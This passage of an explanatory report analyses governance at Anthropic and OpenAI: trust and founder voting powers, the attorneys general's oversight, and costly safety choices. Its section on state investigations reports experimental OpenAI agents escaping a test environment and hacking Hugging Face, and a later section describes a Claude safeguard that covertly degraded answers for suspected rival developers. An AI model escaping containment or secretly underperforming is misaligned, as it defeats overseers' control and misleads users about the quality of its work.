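The trust can veto any charter amendment that would reduce its powers, because Delaware law gives each class of stock its own vote on amendments that would reduce that class's powers, and the trust holds the only Class T share. The charter that loops described in October also let Anthropic turn that share into ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several other classes agreed.

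A company can get around such a veto by writing an exception into the share's terms from the start. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If so, the trust's board majority depends on employees not joining the founders against it.

Employees might be unwilling to weaken the trust. Many may have joined Anthropic because of its mission, and they would see a proposal to weaken the trust as a sign that something had gone wrong. Class E shares carry no claim on profits, so employees can't sell these votes for a share of the gains. But employees often own ordinary stock as well, and the executives the trust is supposed to check control hiring, promotion and dismissal.

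The nearest precedent is discouraging. When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, employees revolted and investors put heavy pressure on the board. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left. OpenAI's employees helped defeat the board without the formal vote that Anthropic's employees would have.

If the founders' share lapsed, Class A holders would control the general vote, which elects three directors. The board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms to slow a takeover, according to KSL. The trust's share has no expiry date. Even if it passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, KSL reports, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. But those provisions leave so much to directors' judgment that whoever chose the directors could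 change a great deal without amending the provisions.

### The argument over whether the trust was real

Until the filing, outsiders could not tell how much power the trust had. In a 2023 article, Anthropic's lawyers explained that a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but they did not say how large. If a few big investors could reach the threshold together, the trust would have power only as long as those investors tolerated it.

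Critics also pointed out that Anthropic was slow to put the trust's powers to use. The lawyers had said the trust would gain a board majority over time, but for years it did not have one. According to Zinner, the trust gained the right to elect four directors only in February 2026. When a director in one of those seats resigned in May, the trust left the seat empty for more than four months.

The critics had few documents to work with, and loops noted that Anthropic had not published the agreement that governs the trust. A separate voting agreement seemed to include the trust as a party and might have bound it to choose particular directors. The charter had no mechanism for shareholders to override the trust, so loops inferred that any such mechanism was in the unpublished trust agreement.

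The October filing settled part of this argument by showing that the trust can elect three directors and nominate a fourth without investors' approval. It is now much less plausible that Amazon, Google or a group of funds might quietly overrule the trust, because the big partners hold nonvoting stock and Class A holders have a minority of the general vote.

But the same filing gave the critics a new reason for doubt. They had asked whether investors could overrule the trust, and the filing showed that the founders might be able to, with employees' help. That is better for the mission than investors having this power if the founders care more about the mission, but it helps little if the trust's main purpose is to restrain the founders.

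A filing also cannot show whether trustees would use their powers against people they know and respect. The trust has never publicly removed a director over a safety decision. This could mean that the directors have handled such decisions well, or that the trustees avoid confrontation. Frazier called the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission but also raised questions about the trustees' independence.

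### How much pressure investors can still apply

Activist funds succeeded at Etsy and Danone without forcing a shareholder vote, because directors feared losing one. Anthropic's directors have little reason for that fear, since outside shareholders cannot elect any director unless the founders are divided. A takeover is just as difficult, because a buyer who acquired every Class A share, including the founders' own, would have 49.9 percent of the general vote and no control over the trust's seats.

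The legal duty would also let Anthropic's board turn down a takeover bid far above what it thought the company was worth, and shareholders couldn't replace the board for doing so. Gadinis gave Ortutay the example of Twitter, whose directors might have considered Elon Musk the wrong person to run a public forum but had to accept such a bid from him. In an essay, Gadinis sets out the argument that directors with this much protection could put the public first and comfortably withstand a falling share price.

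Outside shareholders with $2 million of stock can still bring a balancing suit, and any of them can sell. Selling hurts Anthropic mainly when it needs to raise money, and it will not need to soon. According to Zinner, it expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale. Mowshowitz found that it already had $131 billion on hand. The total is nearly $250 billion, compared with $70.7 billion in contractual payments due in the year after September 2026.

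Anthropic has also committed to spending a much larger sum, roughly $900 billion, over a longer period, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. It can meet those commitments only if its revenue keeps growing or investors provide more money. By Mowshowitz's account, it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, but The Irish Times expected it to burn billions of dollars in its first years as a listed company (*After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, 2026).

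Investors' and suppliers' interests could still influence the board. If Anthropic held back a major model for a year, its sales might fall short while it still had to pay for data centers. Zinner points out that suppliers have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses rent. He adds that the existence of these rights does not show that a supplier has ever used them to pressure the company. They would matter most if Anthropic ran short of cash, as MPower did.

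The founders' wealth also still depends on the share price. At the offering price of $83, each founder's Class A stock was worth about $20 billion, so a 10 percent fall would cost each of them $2 billion on paper. Their pledge to give most of this wealth away weakens their incentive to protect the share price but doesn't remove it, because a founder who plans to give away $16 billion may worry that a lower price would leave less to give.

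### What Anthropic told investors about safety and profit

Anthropic told buyers about its directors' balancing duty on the first page of its prospectus. It also warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Lichtenberg reported. In their letter, the founders describe revenue the company had already given up for safety.

If Anthropic delays a model and its stock falls, these statements make it harder for shareholders to claim that the company hid the possibility. But a warning that Anthropic may put safety first does not oblige it to do so, and it can cite the same passage about balance if it launches the model instead.

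Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates both the danger of AI and how much Anthropic would give up to reduce it. In his reading, it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats making AI systems follow human intentions as a fairly ordinary problem. Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it makes other measures to slow AI development conditional on the whole industry taking part. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI.

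The cautious tone is weak evidence of what the founders intend, because a prospectus has to attract buyers and securities lawyers discourage bold promises that could lead to lawsuits. The point about rivals matters more. Directors can use it to argue that launching serves the mission, since a company that falls behind can't influence how others develop AI. The balancing duty would let them accept that argument every time.

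Anthropic also argues that its caution is good for business. Gadinis describes the company as selling trust and predictability to banks, insurers and drug companies, and notes that it has pledged to keep Claude free of advertising, which would reward the models for holding users' attention. If large customers pay more for safer AI, safety serves both Anthropic's mission and its profits, which makes its commitment more stable in ordinary times. But a good safety record then won't show whether the company would give up profit for safety when its customers don't care, for example if a model is dangerous mostly to people who never use it.

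Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, similarly told Ortutay that she expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. She also wonders whether competition from less restricted Chinese models will lead US companies to relax their own restrictions.

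### The public benefit fund

Anthropic has also set aside 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, for public causes through its own Public Benefit Fund, Lichtenberg reports. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price.

The fund costs other shareholders money because its shares have the same claim on profits as theirs. But Anthropic disclosed the fund before the offering, so public investors could account for it in the price they paid. Existing shareholders, including the founders and employees, probably bore most of the cost.

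The fund cannot vote on general matters, so it gives charities no control over Anthropic's decisions. It also does not make the company's models safer. Anthropic could release a dangerous model and still pay for a great deal of medical research from the profits, and the fund would gain if the release raised the share price. The fund is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will share its wealth, but little evidence about whether the company would hold back a profitable product.

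### Who can restrain the founders?

Anthropic justifies the founders' share by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They started the company with safety as its stated aim, and they understand the technology better than most outside directors could. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* pointed out that without extra votes they would have had only a limited say after the listing. The trust is supposed to add a second, independent judgment, so its rules minimize trustees' exposure to the company's financial results.

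Because two groups must agree, the founders can't fill the board with directors loyal to them, and poorly informed trustees can't easily take over the company by themselves. An investor who wanted to weaken the mission would have to win over both groups or wait for the founders to leave.

This structure works less well when the founders themselves are the problem. They run the company, elect three directors and have a say in choosing the seventh through the nominating committee. They may also be able to overrule the trust with help from their employees. Mowshowitz expects them to largely run Anthropic for as long as the founders' share lasts. The trust can make that harder, but probably can't prevent it without the seventh director.

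The founders could also make a serious mistake while believing that they were following the mission. Kreps worries about "echo chambers" in Silicon Valley, where people sincerely believe that their work is good for humanity and may not ask how anyone would measure the benefit. Employees chosen by the founders might well make the same mistake, so the most useful check would come from people who think differently. The trustees' varied careers could help here, though they look like a weakness when the question is technical.

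Gadinis wants better monitoring rather than stronger voting rights. In his view, governance can protect Anthropic's promise but can't fulfill it alone. The company has led the industry in writing safety rules and has explained clearly how it applies them, but monitoring remains its weak point. Trustees with full control of the board could still miss a danger if they lacked reliable information, while trustees who had that information might embarrass the founders into changing course even if they could not outvote them.

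Better information would not determine who makes the final decision, however. The board has a safety and risk committee, but in October its two members were Narasimhan and Liddell, neither of them an AI researcher. They could use independent technical reports to challenge executives if they received the reports before a release. The trust elected both men and can replace them, so the committee may give the trust more practical influence than its lack of authority over strategy suggests.

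In a podcast episode, *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10*, Frazier and the law professor Roberto Tallarita discussed the arrangement as an experiment in corporate governance (Frazier, 2026). For now, Anthropic's safety depends mainly on the founders, with the trust as a partial check. When fewer than three founders remain, the trust will become the most powerful body in the company, and its trustees will have been chosen by predecessors whom the founders helped to choose.

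## OpenAI: a controlling foundation and two attorneys general

OpenAI, like Anthropic, gives power over its board to a body that is not an ordinary investor. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of the company that makes ChatGPT. State attorneys general supervise nonprofits, so those of Delaware and California can take the Foundation to court if it neglects its mission.

### From capped profits to a PBC

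OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and capped what investors could earn from it. Any profit above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. For example, if the cap was 20 times the investment and a $1 million stake grew to $50 million, the investor would keep $20 million and the nonprofit would get $30 million. OpenAI also promised that the nonprofit would govern any artificial general intelligence (AGI) it built, which left open the possibility of not selling the technology at all.

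In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a PBC that would run the business on its own, while the nonprofit funded work in health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review two months earlier, and California's, Rob Bonta, worked with her. In April 2025 the campaign Not For Private Gain, whose organizers include a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from AI policy groups, objected to the plan in an open letter to both officials.

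In May 2025, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes this decision to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Neither objected to the revised plan, and OpenAI completed it on 28 October 2025.

At that point the Foundation held a 26 percent stake in the new PBC, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The profit caps ended, and in their place the Foundation got a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

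### Control through one class of stock

The Foundation controls the company through its Class N stock, which carries the sole right to appoint directors, rather than through its 26 percent stake. (Anthropic uses the same name for stock with almost no votes.) The Foundation can also remove directors. Not For Private Gain points out that under the PBC's charter, a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove them too, though shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

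If every share has one vote, removing a director over the Foundation's opposition takes about 90 percent of the other shareholders' votes. With that many votes, investors could remove a director for holding back a profitable model, but the Foundation would appoint the replacement.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and deploys its models. It can halt a release even when the company's risk rules allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, whose meetings he attends as an observer.

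Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay models, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that he said nobody had pushed back. The committee has therefore used its power, but outsiders don't know how long the delays lasted or what they cost.

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, also sit on the company's board. OpenAI says this avoids "fragmented governance". It also means that most of the Foundation's directors are judging their own conduct when they assess whether the company's board is serving the mission.

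### What OpenAI promised the two states

California set out its conditions in an agreement with the nonprofit, California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). These are the main ones:

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Mission | The company's mission must be identical to the Foundation's |
| Safety and security decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests |
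| Safety committee | It stays part of the Foundation and has a contractual right to approve the company's safety and security actions |
| Foundation's consent | The company needs it to change the mission, sell itself or create most kinds of stock with votes on directors |
| Independence | Most of the company's directors must be independent, and so must everyone on its audit, pay and nominating committees |
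| Information | The company publishes a yearly report on its mission, and its senior executives are available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter |
| Notice | The state gets 21 days' warning before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a headquarters outside California |

Delaware obtained most of the same commitments, including advance notice of significant changes in governance.

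California's agreement has no end date, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. But the promise of nonprofit control lasts only while the Foundation holds its Class N stock, which the Foundation's board may decide to give up.

The 21 days give the state time to respond but no veto. The period begins only when the attorney general has all the material facts, and the Foundation must pay for any outside experts the state hires to review the plan. An attorney general who still objected would have to persuade the Foundation or go to court.

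If OpenAI breaks the agreement, the state can sue in San Francisco Superior Court. The agreement sets no fines, but a judge could presumably order OpenAI to comply. Bonta also kept his existing powers over charities and made his approval conditional on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him. If OpenAI had misled his office, he could argue that the approval was no longer valid.

### An enforcer that ordinary PBCs lack

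At an ordinary PBC, neither the intended beneficiaries nor any public official can enforce the balancing duty. The beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit are "all of humanity", and under Delaware law the attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents them. She can act without owning stock or proving that investors lost money. Not For Private Gain argues that an attorney general could step in if the Foundation failed to remove company directors who undermined the mission, or if the safety committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

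The attorneys general can also enforce a stricter rule than the balancing duty. Under that duty, the directors of Halden, the invented AI company, could either launch their model or delay it, giving up $300 million in profit to prevent $150 million of expected harm. Under OpenAI's rule, they would have to ignore the $300 million and compare the expected harm with what the public would lose by getting the model later. If the public would lose less than $150 million, they should wait.

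Directors who wanted to launch could still argue, as Anthropic's could, that keeping up with rivals serves the mission. An attorney general would then have to prove that they were really thinking of shareholders, which board minutes are unlikely to show. Not For Private Gain calls for the states to require written records of the safety committee's reasoning at the time of each important decision.

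The rule also applies only to "safety and security issues", and OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets that phrase. The rule might not cover lobbying against a safety law, for instance.

### The states investigate

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that experimental AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Delaware had served its own by early November (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

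On 16 November California sued the Foundation and the company. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

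The suit shows that a state will act against OpenAI, but it is weaker evidence that the 2025 terms made that action possible. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to businesses of every kind, so Bonta could have brought such claims against an ordinary corporation.

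The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI had promised in the memorandum to give the state "timely information about its operations". If the allegation is true, the attorney general still lacked information he needed after a year of promised meetings.

The safety committee's power to halt releases could not have prevented the attack, because the agents were running on models that OpenAI was still testing. The committee also has wider authority that covers development, but its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. The group also could not establish whether the company had told the committee about earlier escapes.

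Enforcement also depends on who holds office and on their other priorities. California officials want OpenAI's jobs and tax revenue as well as its good conduct, and the first promise in the memorandum is to keep both headquarters in the state. State attorneys general rarely act even against ordinary charities, as Fisch and Davidoff Solomon noted, so two investigations and a lawsuit within thirteen months are a lot.

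### Did the conversion weaken the mission?

Not For Private Gain considers the outcome much better than the December 2024 plan but worse than the structure it replaced. In the old structure, the mission came before profit in every decision. Now it comes first only in decisions about safety and security, and on everything else the company's directors have the usual duty to balance it with other interests. The nonprofit also lost its right to govern AGI.

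The nonprofit reportedly owned about 2 percent of the old subsidiary and was entitled to all profits above the caps. It now has a much larger stake but no claim on those profits. Outsiders can't tell whether it gained or lost financially from the exchange, because OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps or the full terms of the warrant.

Critics also worry that the warrant rewards the Foundation for favoring speed over caution. The danger seems modest for any one decision, because the warrant depends on the share price after 15 years, which a few months' delay would rarely affect. The danger would be greater if the directors believed a delay would put OpenAI permanently behind.

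OpenAI promises in its published principles, the OpenAI Charter, to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The attorneys general required the PBC to adopt these principles. But the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain argues that it would have to be there to bind the company legally.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen went further, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony about delayed models is evidence against this. The nonprofit's board had also tried to exert control in 2023 by firing Altman, though the attempt failed within days.

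A year after the deal, *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. The agreement required a second director to serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, about six weeks before the deadline. The report also cites conflicts of interest, including Altman's personal stakes of more than $2 billion in companies that do business with OpenAI.

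OpenAI denies that it gave up its mission. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), addressed to Bonta, says that a petition from nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations "advances serious misconceptions". OpenAI argues that it needs capital and talent to carry out its mission and that the new structure helps it get both. Its *Built to benefit everyone* calls the structure "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today".

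OpenAI can reasonably argue that its Foundation has stronger formal powers than Anthropic's trust. The Foundation appoints the whole board, while Anthropic's trust elects three directors by itself. The Foundation's committee can also stop a release, which Anthropic's trustees cannot. But most of the people who hold OpenAI's stronger powers are also directors of the company they would have to use them against, whereas none of Anthropic's trustees sat on its board in October 2026.

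### Musk's late lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, took his suit over its mission to trial in 2026. The case ended that May with a ruling that he had sued too late.

A court can reject a late claim without deciding whether it is sound, so the ruling leaves open whether OpenAI broke promises to its early supporters. It also does not establish that the new structure protects the mission. An attorney general suing on the public's behalf would bring different claims, with their own deadlines.

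The trial revealed some of OpenAI's inner workings, including the safety committee's delays. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That fits poorly with an agreement that lets the nonprofit overrule the company on safety. But Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so he may have been speaking loosely rather than giving a considered view of the nonprofit's job.

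### What a listing would change

On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed a draft registration statement for a public offering. It made the announcement because it expected the news to leak, and it had not decided on timing, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO*. OpenAI added that some things are easier to do as a private company. The News International's *OpenAI files for IPO, eyes debut within next year; report* (2026) reports that Altman told staff that week to expect a listing "within the next year".

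In September OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it expected. By December it had moved its expected listing to the first half of 2027 and was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). This may make it harder for OpenAI to refuse investors who ask for more say.

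Selling shares to the public would not by itself remove the main safeguards. New shares don't dilute the Foundation's right to appoint directors, because that right belongs to the Class N stock. The mission-only rule would stay in the company's charter, and California's agreement would stay in force. Public investors with $2 million of stock could bring a balancing suit, but they would struggle to challenge a safety decision for ignoring their returns, because the charter forbids directors to consider returns in such decisions.

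Like Anthropic, OpenAI would probably count as a controlled company, which would exempt it from stock exchange rules on independent directors. Its promise to California would still require an independent nominating committee. But the company's board decides which directors are independent, and two directors who joined in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

The Foundation's financial stake is easier to dilute, because it shrinks whenever OpenAI issues new shares to others. A smaller stake would make it easier for investors to remove directors. If the stake fell to 15 percent, removing a director would take about 78 percent of the other shareholders' votes instead of 90 percent.

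The Foundation could also weaken its own control. Bankers might advise OpenAI that investors would pay more if they could elect some of the directors. The Foundation would have to agree, but a higher price would raise the value of its shares, worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, and most of the people deciding would also be directors of the company. California would have 21 days to respond.

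Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm in its first public report that the Foundation's appointment rights and the safety committee's contract will survive the offering. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition has asked Bonta to review the Foundation's governance and get an independent valuation of its assets before the company lists, according to the Economic Security Project. He would probably find it easier to demand changes before the listing than after many thousands of new shareholders have bought shares under the current structure.

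## Safety decisions that cost money

The third test of a kept mission is whether a company gave up profit for its purpose. OpenAI's safety committee has twice formally asked the company to delay a model, but outsiders don't know what either delay cost. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made several decisions that bear on this test, and at least part of the cost is public for some of them.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

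Anthropic sold its Claude models to the US military under contracts that prohibited using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the term. The company refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

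President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The government had never publicly applied this label to an American company, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay about who could make Anthropic stop building more powerful models.

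Anthropic lost a $200 million contract, a small sum for a company whose sales reached an annual rate of $47 billion in May (*Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*, 2026). The blacklisting threatened much larger losses. Anthropic said the government's retaliation could cost it billions of dollars, according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*. By September it was saying it had already lost billions in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

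A company asking a court for urgent help has a reason to estimate its losses high. A loss of $2 billion would be about 4 percent of a year's sales at the May rate. But Anthropic kept its two restrictions after it could see what they were costing, which makes this the clearest case so far of an AI lab accepting a financial loss to keep a principle.

Courts have divided over the government's response. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco struck down the designation. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers but wrote that national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (quoted in Weinger 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and an order that barred military contractors from doing business with Anthropic.

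Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The case was still unresolved when Anthropic's shares began trading five weeks later.

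The refusal may also have helped Anthropic commercially. Many of its business customers want AI they can trust, and *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that the fight with the Pentagon strengthened Anthropic's reputation for trustworthiness. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in late May, but its revenue was also growing very fast, so the higher valuation is weak evidence that the refusal paid for itself. But Anthropic's prospectus warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

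Little evidence connects the decision to Anthropic's duties as a PBC. Axios wrote that the company's PBC status had "arguably" come to the fore in the dispute, but Anthropic's public reasons were that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The lawsuits concerned free speech and government purchasing, and no known board record shows directors balancing profit against the public benefit.

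An ordinary company's board could probably have refused too, by arguing that its customers' trust was worth more than military sales. The PBC form would have mattered more if the directors had expected shareholders to lose money even in the long run. The pressure also came from a powerful customer, whereas the main worry about listed PBCs is that shareholders will object to the cost of a mission.

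Not everyone agrees that the refusal served the public. The appeals court's majority took seriously Hegseth's argument that a heavily restricted model might shut down during a military operation. A board that accepted this argument could have cited the same charter purpose to justify agreeing to the Pentagon's terms.

### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better than earlier models at hacking. Selected organizations in a program called Project Glasswing could use it to secure their own software. About 200 organizations in more than fifteen countries had access by June, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*.

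Anthropic faced a choice like that of Halden, the invented AI company whose new model could help criminals break into hospital networks. Anthropic chose to wait before offering its model's level of capability to the general public. On 9 June it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that pass risky requests about biology and hacking to a weaker model. Most customers waited about two months for this level of capability.

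Anthropic's founders told investors that they had given up substantial revenue by holding back the model, but they gave no figure. If an immediate release would have raised sales by 5 percent, for example, waiting two months would have cost Anthropic about $390 million in sales, based on an annual rate of $47 billion. It would also have lost any customers who signed with a rival in the meantime.

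Anthropic may have recovered some of that money. Limiting access to a model reputed to be dangerous is good publicity, and the organizations in Project Glasswing got to know the product before their competitors did. Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Releasing Mythos early could also have been expensive, because if criminals had used it to attack hospitals or banks, Anthropic might have faced lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of cautious customers.

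The restriction may therefore have been both a sacrifice for safety and a sound business decision. The founders' letter describes it as a cost the company accepted for safety, which is closer to the purpose in Anthropic's charter than anything the company said about the Pentagon. But the letter was written for investors and doesn't show how the directors weighed the decision.

A government order led to a second interruption that June. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. The suspension presumably cost it money, but obeying a government order doesn't show whether a company would stop on its own.

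### Dropping the promise to pause

The strongest evidence on the other side is a change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, published in September 2023, set out the safety measures that each level of AI capability would require. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if its models reached a level before the required measures were ready.

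On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this commitment. The table lists the main changes described in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI.

| Subject | Earlier versions | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, unless rivals were not taking similar measures | No commitment to pause |
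| Existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Security strong enough to stop governments from stealing models | Required at a higher level of capability | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Safety goals | Broad standards for future models | A published list of specific but nonbinding goals |
| Reporting | Reports on individual models | Also an overall risk report every three to six months, covering some models used only inside the company |

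Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), the company says that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Halden's six-month delay was worth $150 million in prevented harm. But if a careless rival releases an equally dangerous model after one month, criminals can use that one instead. Halden's delay then prevents only $25 million of harm, assuming the danger is spread evenly over the six months. Halden also loses more than the original $300 million, because some of its customers leave for the rival.

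The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid admitting that a model had become dangerous, since doing so could trigger expensive measures or a pause. Karnofsky, who led the revision, added in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to change the policy, although readers could easily think the company was binding itself.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They point out that a real pause would have been a credible warning because it was costly, and might have prompted governments to act. A report in which Anthropic admits to high risk while justifying a release would attract far less attention. They eventually came to view the change more favorably, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they would rather the company be honest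 about the limits of its commitment than make a promise it would not keep. They still worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* links the revision to Anthropic's fundraising. The company raised $30 billion that same month, and investors who buy at such a high valuation expect very fast growth, which a pause would interrupt. The essay also cites a prediction market in which people bet on whether Anthropic would ever pause under its policy. The odds of a pause fell from about one in three to 2 percent as the company revised the policy and its valuation rose.

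The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Competition alone could have led Anthropic to the same decision, and nobody has reported that investors asked for the change.

In the revision, Anthropic gave up a promise that would have made it more embarrassing to choose profit over safety later. The revision was not a choice of profit over safety in a particular release. Anthropic removed no existing protection, and according to the July update, the situation the company fears, in which it would have to pause alone, "has not yet arisen".

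The revision also comes closer to the language of a PBC than the other decisions do. In the policy, Anthropic argues that responsible developers who fell behind would lose their ability to "advance the public benefit". It thus uses public benefit to justify keeping up with its rivals, though a more cautious board could use the same idea to justify stopping. Shareholders had no vote on the change because the policy is separate from the charter.

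### Slowing down only if rivals do

Since the revision, Anthropic has argued for a coordinated slowdown in AI development. On 4 June, three days after it filed confidentially to go public, it published an article saying the world should have the option to slow or pause the most advanced work. The slowdown would depend on an enforceable agreement among developers worldwide. Mowshowitz finds the same position in Anthropic's prospectus.

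When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). In November Amodei proposed a law that would make every leading lab wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Such a law would solve the problem in the Halden example, because the careless rival would have to wait too. Caution would also cost Anthropic much less, because it would no longer lose customers during a delay. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is using regulation to protect itself from competition.

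Offering to slow down if everyone else does costs a company nothing until the others agree, so the offer doesn't yet count as a sacrifice. It could be sincere, and an agreement might make everyone safer, but a company that expects no agreement can make the same offer without risk. Anthropic's current scaling policy has the same weakness. Anthropic has committed to following its own recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so, and it decides when it is confident enough.

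A company that fears careless rivals can also justify measures that happen to protect its lead. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its technical documentation described a safeguard that made the model give worse answers, without notice, to anyone it classified as using it to develop a competing advanced AI system. Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, called this "secret sabotage", according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. About a day later Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible, but kept the restriction.

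Someone who thinks Anthropic is more careful than its competitors could defend the restriction as a safety measure, but it also hindered those competitors. Outsiders can't separate the safety motive from the competitive one, and a PBC's directors aren't required to separate them.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

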